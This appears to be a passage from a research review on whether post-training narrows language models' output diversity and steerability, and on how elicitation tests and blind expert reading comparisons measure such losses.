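### How much sameness is already in the base model

A base model can give varied answers and still strongly favour some of them. Fortier and colleagues argue that a model learns these preferences in pretraining and that post-training only brings them out.

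They began with the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and collected 50 answers to each from four tuned models at every stage of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity between answers was already above 0.7 for most requests, and later stages raised it only a little. Nearly the same requests had the most similar answers at each stage. But this comparison leaves out the base models, so the similarity could have come from pretraining or from supervised fine-tuning. A similarity of 0.7 is also weak evidence of repetition, since Schaeffer and colleagues found about the same figure for answers that expressed different ideas.

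In their second, more informative experiment, they fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, then asked it for 100 metaphors about each of five subjects (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). None of the 30 metaphors concerned these subjects or used the images that models usually produce for them. The model still clearly favoured one image for every subject except hope, so it must have learned those preferences before the fine-tuning.

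Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor about each subject to the training data. When the metaphor used the model's most common image for that subject, the image appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1% to 12%. Adding comparisons with food, such as time as a sandwich, did not lead the model to use them, and 48% of its metaphors about time still used a river.

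They conclude that supervised fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. This is too strong, because in their own follow-up the model learned the food metaphor for time when the training data contained it five to seven times. Commercial training sets can have millions of examples, so a stock image could easily appear that often.

Finally, they tested three base models directly. With a bare prompt ("Here is a metaphor about time: time is"), Llama's answers were varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", Llama chose a river 87% of the time, OLMo 3 chose a thief 85% of the time and Qwen3 chose a thief 76% of the time. Time is a favourable example for showing this convergence, as it was in the dispute over *Artificial Hivemind*. For nostalgia, the most common image made up only 16% to 31% of the answers.

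The cheerful opening made the base models write like chatbots, possibly because their pretraining data included chatbots' answers. Fortier and colleagues suggest something similar for Qwen3, which converged with less prompting. If so, some of the sameness in a recent base model comes from the post-training of earlier models, which makes it a less clean reference than it seems.

These results don't contradict the losses in OLMo 3, because the variety of a base model's output depends on what kind of text the prompt resembles. A tester should therefore run the base model with both a bare prompt and one that has an assistant-style opening. The difference between the two results is the variety lost from the assistant-style opening alone. Any further drop in the tuned model is a better estimate of what post-training removed than the total drop from the bare prompt.

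### Checking the loss against correct answers

Maths and code allow a stricter test, because a program can check whether a varied set of answers includes a correct one. *Pass@k*, the same measure as the pass@N mentioned earlier, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Testers usually make *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, count the *c* correct ones and calculate

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

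C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, so the fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen attempts are wrong.

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 10% of its attempts. After training, the model solves seven of them in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other three.

| Attempts allowed | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
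| Tuned model | 63% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A benchmark that allows one attempt would show a huge improvement and miss the loss of three problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. For maths, they used models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. The models came from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and from Llama 3.1. The tuned models were better at the first attempt on all six benchmarks, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

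With that many attempts, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 such problems, and the tuned model to 23 of its 25, so few were solved by bad reasoning alone. On harder competition problems, the base model had a sound solution to five of six and the tuned model to four of six, but six problems are too few to conclude much.

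The paper also covers code, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. But the code runs started from models that had already had some post-training, so they measure only the effect of reinforcement learning.

Pass@k can't prove that a model has lost an ability. If training lowers the chance of a correct attempt from 1% to 0.01%, pass@256 falls from 92% to 2.5%, even though the model can still solve the problem. Pass@k also depends on the sampling settings. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for their main comparison, but a tuned model with more concentrated probabilities might solve more problems at a higher temperature.

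On easy problems, the loss may not appear in pass@16. In the OLMo 3 study, every model had a pass@16 of 94% to 97% on GSM8K. The narrowing appeared when Karouzos and colleagues took the most common of 16 answers, which raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4. The Think model had little room to improve, but its 16 answers were also nearly identical, so the extra attempts added almost no information.

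Later work questions whether reinforcement learning must have this effect. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed well ahead of their base models up to 16 attempts. Sixteen attempts are too few to test the claim, because the base models in the earlier study often needed many more to catch up. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) provides better evidence. Its method uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the limit of what a base model can solve, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 improved for base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families.

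The teacher's guidance probably explains much of the difference. Yue and colleagues had found that a model can learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger model's solutions. Together, the results suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts tends to narrow it, and that developers can offset this by adding solutions from other sources.

### Variety among usable answers

A user gains nothing from variety among answers that don't work. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* tests Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models and their tuned versions on 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each task describes some inputs, and the model can write any function that processes them. A program counts as usable if it runs on every test input and returns something, and two programs count as the same if they give the same outputs.

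The preference-tuned models often looked less varied when failed programs counted towards variety, but with those excluded, they produced more variety than either the base models or the models with only supervised fine-tuning. Although their working programs differed less from one another, they produced so many more of them that the total variety was higher.

Suppose each model makes 100 attempts. The base model writes 10 working programs, all different, and the tuned model writes 90 working programs of 30 kinds. The tuned model has given the user three times as many usable ideas. But if the tester keeps sampling until the base model also has 90 working programs, which takes about 900 attempts, those programs may be of 80 kinds. The first comparison is better for choosing a product, but the second is better for detecting erosion because it measures the range of programs a model can write,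 however rarely it succeeds.

The size of the advantage is uncertain because the paper's pairwise formula, as printed, also counts two programs as different when one works and the other fails. A model that wrote the same working program half the time and broken code the other half would score about 0.5 for variety.

The paper found a similar advantage for preference-tuned models on 100 story prompts, but that result depends on GPT-4.1-mini's judgments of both the quality of the stories and how similar they were. The score for a pair is the product of the two quality scores and the difference between the stories. Two stories that each have a quality score of 0.9 and differ by 0.3 get 0.24, while two with quality scores of 0.4 that differ by 0.7 get only 0.11. If the judge overrates polished prose, as some judges do, the score will also overstate the tuned model's variety.

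### Human feedback and AI feedback

None of these experiments compares human ratings with AI feedback while keeping everything else the same. The clearest evidence about human feedback comes from Kirk and colleagues, whose reward model learned from people's choices, but that evidence covers only one task and fairly small models. The poetry ratings that West and Potts collected suggest that human raters wouldn't protect originality either, but no model was trained on those ratings.

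The evidence about AI feedback is thinner. The Instruct line of OLMo 3 lost 23 points of variety during DPO on data that included pairs judged by GPT models. But those pairs were mixed with others, and the Instruct line had more variety left to lose at that stage than the Think line. The largest loss in the study, 62 points, came from imitating the solutions of two other models, which involves no feedback. Yue and colleagues measured losses from training with automatic checks of correct answers, so their results aren't evidence about either kind of feedback.

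In theory, human and AI feedback should both narrow a model, because the sharpening formula depends on the size of the rewards and not on who gives them. AI feedback might do so faster. People may split 60 to 40 over two good stories, while a judge model that consistently picks the same one creates a larger gap in reward. To test this, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same pairs of answers, one with people's choices and one with a judge model's, then compare how varied the two copies' answers are.

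### Closed models

Outsiders can use this design only if a developer releases both models, and the developers of closed frontier models seldom release the base. West and Potts note that the vast majority of users only ever deal with tuned models. The evidence therefore comes from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, often only 7 or 8 billion. It also mostly concerns variety. Only the poetry contest involved asking people about anything close to taste, and none of the experiments tested coherence over a long text.

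Nobody outside OpenAI can use this method to find out whether post-training caused GPT-5.2's weaker prose. OpenAI could run the comparison itself and publish the results without releasing the base model. Until a developer does so, outsiders can only compare one tuned release with the next.

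## Is the ability gone, or is it only no longer the default?

Most of the losses in the last section appeared when testers made plain requests, so they may only be changes in default behaviour. In an extreme example from the slides for *SimpleStrat*, a method for getting more varied answers, a language model invited to play rock-paper-scissors answered "rock" 99 times in 100. That result doesn't show that the model had lost the ability to answer "paper".

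A better prompt can fix a changed default but not a lost ability. A developer can fix the default for all users by adding a line to the hidden instructions that come before each conversation. To restore a lost ability, the developer has to retrain the model or go back to the old version.

### How an elicitation test works

*Elicitation* means trying to get a model to show a behaviour it doesn't show by default. To find out whether an ability is gone, a tester asks for the missing quality in several ways, with increasing effort, and puts the same effort into the earlier version of the model. The tester might start with a plain request, then name the quality, then ask for a list of different answers, then add examples, and finally give an expert a day to refine the prompt.

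The table shows three possible results of such a test, using invented numbers. Each number is the effective number of plots in ten stories.

| | Old version | New version: default changed | New version: ability harder to reach | New version: ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Request for different plots | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Expert's best prompt | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

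A tester who stopped at the plain request could not tell the three new versions apart.

Equal effort means the same number of prompts, outputs and hours for each version. The prompts themselves can differ, because a prompt refined on the old version may suit the new one badly. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, by Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, gives a small example of a fair design by comparing three ways of getting several answers (all at once, one after another, and independently) under matched budgets. The tester should also choose the best prompt on one set of requests and report its results on another, since the best of 50 prompts will look good partly by luck.

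Raising the temperature takes the least effort, but it may not achieve much. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Liu's finding that, after tuning, 40% to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark got answers that all had the same meaning. It attributes this to the probabilities the model has learned, not to the sampling method. Most of those questions have a correct answer, though, so some of the sameness is desirable.

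### Training a model towards one side

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking et al.), the most detailed study of lost steerability, separates two effects that can each occur without the other. In *default collapse*, a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective. In *steerability loss*, explicit instructions to take another perspective become less effective.

The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. Each question has two reasonable answers, which represent opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained a separate copy of a model towards each end of each dimension, twelve in all, and tested the copies on questions left out of training, including every question about work and family.

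Each copy answered under a neutral prompt and under instructions to follow each side. A question counted as steerable only if the model favoured the requested answer under both instructions. A model that always favoured the same answer would score 0%, and one that chose at random would score about 25%. A third test measured *recognition* by asking the model to identify which answer expressed a described view, again for both sides.

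The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1 after supervised fine-tuning towards one side, and after a later repair.

| | Before training | After one-sided training | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both instructions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both views | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows instructions in its own words (1 to 7) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

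The repair was further training on recognition questions alone, with no instructions to adopt a view. It restored steerability to slightly above its original level after a few updates, and most of the copies kept their trained default. In one of the twelve, however, the default was largely lost, falling to 35%.

Preference training can remove a model's default while leaving it steerable. When Dierking and colleagues applied DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, the default collapsed almost completely at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80% under the weakest pressure and fell below 25% under the strongest. A tester who used only neutral prompts would have seen no difference between these copies.

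### Can't or won't?

A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can't tell which answer fits the requested view, or because it can tell but gives the trained answer anyway. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. When a model failed to follow the instruction, it usually also failed to recognize the fitting answer to the same question, so they attribute most of the loss to "can't".

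The copies may instead have acquired a habit of picking the trained side in any question of this form, which would explain the evidence at least as well. After training, they recognised both views on 11% of questions, well below the 25% expected from random choices, so they must often have picked the same answer whichever view the question described. The repair would have broken such a habit, because the untrained side was the correct answer to half of its questions.

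The free-form answers also suggest that training changed the copies' default without removing the ability. In this test, the copies answered in their own words instead of choosing between two options. When told to argue against its trained side, a copy scored 5.12 on average, down from 6.28 before training. Since 4 is neutral, the copies still leaned towards the view they were asked for, which would be hard if they could no longer recognise it.

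Recognition and steerability did not always go together. Before training, Llama-3.1 could follow both instructions on 88% of questions but recognised both views on only 76%, so on at least 12% of questions it followed both instructions without passing the recognition test. In a replication with political survey questions, one-sided training lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Dierking and colleagues say that the repair doesn't prove that lost recognition causes lost steerability, partly because the two kinds of prompt are worded similarly.

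The researchers acknowledge that the set-up is artificial. Real post-training combines many aims, whereas each copy here learned to favour one side of one value. They ran each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. A judge model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated the free-form answers. In the multiple-choice tests, the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A and B, but after the repair seven of the twelve copies gave the two letters a combined probability of less than 20%. The other five gave them at least 50% and had the same average steerability as all twelve, 95%, so the low probabilities probably didn't distort the result much.

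*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) provides some evidence from ordinary models. It found that released instruction-tuned models adapt poorly to information in the prompt, such as examples of one person's answers. A different kind of post-training avoided most of the damage. In 33 comparisons on free-text data, models trained that way did as well as their base models in 28, better in four and worse in one. Post-training therefore doesn't have to reduce this ability, though the usual kind seems to.

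### One answer that covers many

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that some of the variety that seems to be lost between answers now appears within each answer. They compared the small base Llama 2 model with its chat version on open-ended and controversial questions. On the controversial ones, the chat model's answers to the same question were more alike, with an average word overlap of 0.36 compared with 0.17 for the base model. The chat model's answers were also about eleven times as long, and more of them presented both sides.

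Lake and colleagues then looked for useful content that the chat model had lost. They drew five answers from the base model for each question and had GPT-4 rate how fully the chat model's answer covered each one. Base answers containing something the chat model's answer lacked tended to be unhelpful. One was just a block of computer data. They conclude that tuning suppresses little useful information.

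That conclusion is reasonable for information, because one answer can report five opinions, but it doesn't carry over to fiction, because one story can't have five plots. GPT-4 also judged both coverage and helpfulness, and it may have undervalued content in the base model's rougher prose.

In a second experiment, they prompted base models with example answers and hints about which words to use. The base models' answers then resembled the chat model's answers as closely as the chat model's answers resembled each other. This supports the view that tuning mostly selects from what a base model can already do. But the question for erosion is whether the tuned model can still do what the base model could.

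### Asking for a distribution

*Verbalized sampling* tests that direction. The tester asks for five responses at once, each with its probability, and may ask for unlikely ones only. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, developed the method from a theory about raters. They suggest that people prefer familiar text, so the reward contains a bonus for text that the base model finds probable. If α is the size of the bonus and β is the strength of the reward, as in the earlier formula, equally good answers end up with probabilities

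π∗(*y*|*x*) ∝ π_base(*y*|*x*)^(1 + αβ)

Suppose three equally good answers have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and αβ is 2. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The model now produces the most common answer more often, even though it is no better than the others. The less common answers are still possible, and a different prompt may elicit them.

To test whether raters favor familiar text, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. Familiar text may also be clearer, so part of this preference could reflect quality.

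In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the embedding diversity of direct requests. When asked directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", the model wrote three times about a woman called Elara who vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a friend's curt email, the last star going out and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song.

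People noticed the difference too. Annotators rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One at a time | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list, while for poems and stories the probabilities seem to have added something. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested simple questions with many valid answers and found no consistent benefit from the probabilities. GPT-4o's first 100 answers covered 92.8% of the valid ones when it was asked to list them all, and 87.2% with verbalized sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues' reanalysis of *Artificial Hivemind* also found that prompting raises variety, so the general result doesn't depend on this one method.

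The most relevant test compared the 70-billion-parameter Tulu models with their base model, whose poems had a diversity of 45.4%. With direct requests, diversity fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, less than a quarter of the base model's. Verbalized sampling kept diversity at about 30%, two thirds of the base model's.

The method recovered 19.5 of the 34.6 points lost, which suggests that about 56% of the lost variety, not two thirds, was still available but no longer the default. This figure is rough, because Zhang and colleagues compared every prompt with a single figure for the base model. The true loss is larger if a better prompt would also have made the base model more varied, and smaller if some of the base model's variety came from bad poems.

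The recovered variety may also differ from the original variety. When a model writes five answers in a list, it can see the earlier ones and avoid repeating them. The tuned models that West and Potts tested also avoided repeats when they generated random numbers. This won't matter to a user who wants five ideas, but *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* reports that methods for diversifying a small set of answers start to produce repeats when a user keeps asking for more. A tester should therefore ask for hundreds of answers as well as five.

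### A million poems

In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) looked for rare behaviour by collecting a very large sample. They had 19 models each write a prompt for every combination of 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects, which gave 70,680 prompts. Sixteen tuned open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, then wrote about 1.1 million poems from these prompts.

The poems were highly repetitive. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and one small OpenAI model used "quiet" in 66%. But each model rhymed between 3,794 and 6,929 different words within two lines of each other. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of all uses, and thousands of other pairs made up the rest. Matthews and Hamilton call the models "lazy", meaning that the models can produce varied work but rarely do.

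The study shows that a small sample can badly underestimate a model's range. However, each model's rhymes come from poems on 248 subjects, and a poem about incarceration needs different words from one about a wedding. The range across subjects therefore doesn't show how many different poems a model could write about a single subject.

Some of the rare words are also mistakes, such as "unrelentless" and "dimened", and the researchers make no claim about the quality of the poems. In a collection of 1,442 human poems, the top 1% of rhyming pairs made up only 12% of uses, but most pairs in such a small collection probably occur once or twice, which keeps that share low. Most importantly for erosion, the study includes no base models or earlier versions, so it can't show whether a tuned model that rhymes 5,000 words came from a base model that rhymed 10,000.

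Schapiro and colleagues found hidden variety by changing models' parameters directly. In the word-listing test described earlier, about a quarter of the words came from each model's ten most frequent words. Changing the parameters cut that share by 10 percentage points. The models clearly already had the ability to produce the other words, but users of commercial chatbots cannot make this change.

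### How much survives?

The evidence suggests that models can still produce varied output but no longer do so by default. A one-line change to a prompt recovers much of the lost variety, and people can see the difference. The evidence doesn't show that all of it can be recovered, because the only direct comparison with a base model left a gap that nobody has closed by prompting.

Steerability is less robust to training. After heavy one-sided training, a direct instruction failed on almost every multiple-choice question, and released models show a weaker form of the same problem. This matters for variety too, because every prompt in this section works only if the model responds to instructions. If a new version is less steerable, users who lose the old default may also be unable to get it back by prompting.

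None of these experiments tested restraint or coherence over a long text. Restraint may be harder to recover with a prompt than variety. A user can forbid metaphors, but a good writer keeps some and cuts others. An instruction to "use only the good ones" helps only if the model can tell which ones are good.

### When only an expert can reach it

The definition of erosion used so far counts an ability as surviving if a competent user could reach it with a reasonable prompt. It is difficult to classify an ability that survives in this sense but that almost nobody benefits from.

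Suppose the old version wrote stories rated 8 out of 10 for everyone. The new one writes stories rated 5 by default and 8 with a prompt that 2% of users discover. Users now get 5.06 on average, barely more than the 5 they would get if the ability were gone. Whether the ability is gone or just no longer the default matters mainly to the developer, who could give everyone that prompt if it doesn't make the model worse at other tasks.

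An expert may also supply the quality the test is meant to find. If the prompt specifies the plot, the images and the last line, a good story is partly the expert's work. Lake and colleagues' word hints raise the same problem, because they came from the answers the base model was supposed to imitate. The tester can guard against this by requiring one general prompt, fixed in advance, to work on a hundred unseen requests.

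The choice of prompter can also affect the results more than the choice of model. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites evidence that prompts account for more of the differences in originality than models do. If one expert tests the old version and another tests the new one, the result may mostly reflect differences between the experts. Each expert should test both versions, in random order and without knowing which is which.

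### What a failed attempt proves

A successful attempt proves more than a failed one if the success is repeatable. Lake and colleagues consider it reasonable to say that a capacity exists if a prompt can evoke it consistently, a standard that one good story in 500 would not meet.

Failures are stronger evidence that the ability is gone when the tester has tried many different prompts. If a share *s* of reasonable prompts would work, the chance that *n* independent prompts all fail is (1 − *s*)^*n*. After 20 failures, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of such prompts work, and after 100 failures, fewer than 3%. But 20 variations by one person are far from independent, so a few prompts from each of several people are stronger evidence.

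A failure also means little unless the same procedure succeeds with the old version. If nobody can get a restrained story out of either version, the prompts may be poor, or the old version may never have had the ability.

Even a thorough search with prompts can miss an ability that a little training would bring back. The copies of Llama-3.1 ignored a direct instruction on 99% of questions, yet their steerability returned after training that contained no such instructions. Fine-tuning can also achieve things in prose that prompts don't. In an experiment covered in the next section, training on an author's books reversed expert readers' preferences. A developer can therefore end the test with a short training run. Repeating that run on a model that never had the ability would show how much of the result is new learning.

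Users can't retrain a commercial model, so what matters to them in practice is how often people succeed with a given amount of effort. Suppose twelve writers each spend a day with both versions of a model, and ten get a convincing unrhymed poem from the old version but only two from the new one. The two successes show that the new version can still write such a poem, but the eight writers who succeeded only with the old version have good reason to complain.

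## How is a blind expert comparison run, and what have such comparisons found?

In a blind expert comparison, skilled readers choose between two finished texts without knowing who or what wrote them. This is the most direct way to measure restraint, voice and other qualities that only skilled readers notice reliably. Each judgment costs far more than one from a judge model. Most researchers who have used the method compared AI with people, so their results don't show whether a new model writes worse than an old one.

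### Setting up the comparison

A developer who wants to know whether a new version writes less restrained stories than the old one first needs readers who can recognise restraint. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts programmes in creative writing for *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. Surge AI uses screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors for its writing leaderboard. A test of legal memos would need lawyers instead.

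Both versions then answer the same prompts at the same settings. The developer should fix the prompts in advance and use each model's first answer, because hand-picking answers would make the results depend partly on the judgment of whoever picked them. Using many prompts matters more than collecting many answers to each, since a result from ten prompts may hold only for those ten. Surge AI mixes everyday requests, such as bedtime stories and emails to a landlord, with harder ones, such as a poem in the style of the 1950s Beat writers.

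The two texts should differ only in their writing. The developer removes model names and stray formatting, sets a length limit and randomises which text comes first. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), readers also could not see the automated scores or one another's verdicts.

In a *forced choice*, the reader has to pick one text. A reader who sees no difference will pick roughly at random, which pulls the result towards 50% but doesn't favour either version. Chakrabarty and colleagues also asked readers to explain their choice in two or three sentences, with evidence from the text. The explanations show whether a reader was judging restraint or something else, and help identify careless readers. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations.

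The developer should collect all the verdicts in the same period. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people's standards rise even when the pair of models stays the same, so last year's ratings of the old version aren't comparable with this year's ratings of the new one.

Finally, several readers should judge at least some of the same pairs, so that the developer can measure agreement. The usual statistic is *kappa*:

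κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is how often two readers agree, and *P*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If readers choose each version half the time, *P*ₑ is 0.5, and agreement on 75% of pairs gives a κ of 0.5. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two readers.

A low κ can be misleading when readers strongly favor one version. If readers each choose the old version 90% of the time, two of them would agree on 82% of pairs by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agreed on 82%, κ would be 0 despite their strong preference for the old version.

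### How many comparisons are enough?

*Power* is the chance that a test detects a preference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. If experts prefer one version in a share *p* of pairs, the number of independent comparisons needed is about

*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a 60–40 preference, the numerator is about 1.94 and the denominator is 0.01, so the test needs 194 comparisons. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

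These figures assume that every comparison is independent, but one reader's choices tend to lean the same way. The correction multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of comparisons per reader and ρ is the correlation between one reader's choices. With 30 comparisons per reader and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 3.9. For a 60–40 preference, a correlation of 0.1 means that individual readers' rates vary around 60% with a standard deviation of about 15 points.

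The table includes this correction and gives the cost at $7.50 per comparison, the rate Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their experts for judging quality.

| True preference | Independent comparisons | Comparisons at 30 per reader | Readers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 194 | about 760 | 26 | $5,700 |
| 55–45 | about 780 | about 3,050 | 102 | $23,000 |
| 50.6–49.4 | about 54,500 | about 213,000 | about 7,100 | $1.6 million |

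The last row is the margin that a judge model with 53% agreement would produce for a true 60–40 decline. Experts would see the full margin, so they can detect the decline for a few thousand dollars.

Recruiting more readers and giving each of them fewer comparisons is more efficient. At ten comparisons each, the factor drops to 1.9, and 37 readers could detect a 60–40 preference with about 370 comparisons. At a correlation of 0.1, one person's verdicts can count as at most ten independent ones, however many they give, so a panel of 15 could never reach the 194 needed.

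Verdicts on the same pair are also correlated. If κ is 0.41, three readings of one pair give about as much information as 1.6 independent readings. The developer should therefore have multiple readers judge only enough pairs to estimate κ, and spend the rest of the budget on new pairs.

Many studies are too small to detect the differences they look for. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, three annotators rated the texts in 50 pairs, and one annotator compared each of another 30 pairs. With 30 comparisons counted as wins and losses, a study can reliably detect only a preference of about 75–25 or stronger. More comparisons don't guarantee a clear result. Roongta and colleagues found a crowd comparison for *SlopBench* too noisy to interpret.

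### Experts and general readers on the same texts

Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the most thorough published example and preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The MFA writers and three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same 20 excerpts by the author, description of the author's style and detailed account of what the new passage should contain.

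The 28 writers then served as expert readers, though none judged their own work. The researchers also recruited 516 general readers with college degrees. Three experts and about 20 general readers compared each human text with an AI text for quality, and separately for closeness to the author's style.

In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages that the writers and models were trying to imitate.

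| | Quality: odds ratio | Chose AI | κ | Style: odds ratio | Chose AI | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, prompted models | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
| General readers, prompted models | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Experts, fine-tuned models | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| General readers, fine-tuned models | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

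An odds ratio above 1 means that readers preferred the AI text. Each ratio is the odds of choosing the AI text divided by the odds of choosing the human text, so reading it as ordinary odds exaggerates the preference. If 58% choose the AI text, the odds are 1.38 for the AI text and 0.72 for the human text, and the ratio is about 1.9. The percentages for the prompted models come from reversing this calculation. An odds ratio of 0.13, which Chakrabarty and colleagues describe as part of a "six- to eight-fold" preference, means that experts chose the human text a little less than three times as often as the AI text.

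When the models were only prompted, experts and general readers disagreed about which texts were better written. A developer who asked only general readers would have concluded that the models already wrote slightly better than trained writers. The general readers hardly agreed with one another about individual pairs, but across thousands of verdicts, their small overall preference for the AI texts was clearly more than chance.

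After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI texts. The expert result is less certain than the total of 10,920 judgments makes it look, because experts made only 1,440 of them. Only 270 of those concerned the quality of the fine-tuned models' work, and they covered 30 AI texts, each paired with three human ones.

Chakrabarty and colleagues' margins of error account for correlation between verdicts by the same reader, but not between verdicts on the same pair. With a κ of 0.67, the 270 judgments carry about as much information as 115 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval for the experts' 58% then runs from about 49% to 67%, which includes an even split. The rise from 27% to 58% is far too large to be chance, as is the experts' preference for the fine-tuned models' style. It is less certain that experts preferred the quality of the fine-tuned texts to that of the human ones.

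*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports higher figures for what appears to be the same group of experts, who preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and AI writing in 62% afterwards. Chakrabarty and Dhillon may have counted each pair once, by the majority of its three readers. If three readers each independently choose the human text 73.5% of the time, the majority chooses it 82.7% of the time. In the same way, a 58% preference for AI text becomes 62%. Majority verdicts make a preference look stronger, so a developer should use the same counting method for every version.

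The experiment also bears on whether an ability is gone or only hard to reach. Prompts with twenty excerpts and a style guide, far more than most users would include, still didn't produce prose that experts liked. Fine-tuning did, at a median cost of $81 per author. The size of an author's collected works made almost no difference, which fits the idea that training brought out an ability the model already had. But the models may also have learned the styles from the books, and the comparison included no base model or earlier version.

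### Why studies conflict

Other researchers' findings range from a preference for AI stories to near-total rejection of them. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, attribute much of this disagreement to differences between readers. They combined five datasets, totaling 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and report how often readers preferred the AI text in four of the datasets.

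| Readers | AI texts | Human texts | Preferred AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Film synopses by a small fine-tuned model | Synopses by average writers | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | Stories by 12 models | Stories by writing students | 23.0% |
| 6 literary experts | Synopses by GPT-4 | Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | Stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | Stories from *The New Yorker* | 2.2% |

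Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a small statistical model to predict from these features which of two stories the reader would prefer, and recorded which features helped most. They then sorted the readers into two groups by which features mattered most for them, and most of the lay readers fell into one group and most of the experts into the other. Choices in the lay group depended more on readability and sentence structure, while those in the expert group depended more on the range of themes, sentence rhythm and emotional tone.

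This probably explains part of the conflict, but the human writers also get better further down the table. The business students compared the small model's synopses with those of average writers, while the critics compared models with *The New Yorker*. Swapping the two groups of judges might not have changed the results.

The grouping has a similar weakness. Readers in different datasets read different stories, and a feature can help predict a person's choices only if it varies among the stories that person read. Two people with identical taste could therefore end up in different groups. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish causes and that the line between experts and non-experts is approximate.

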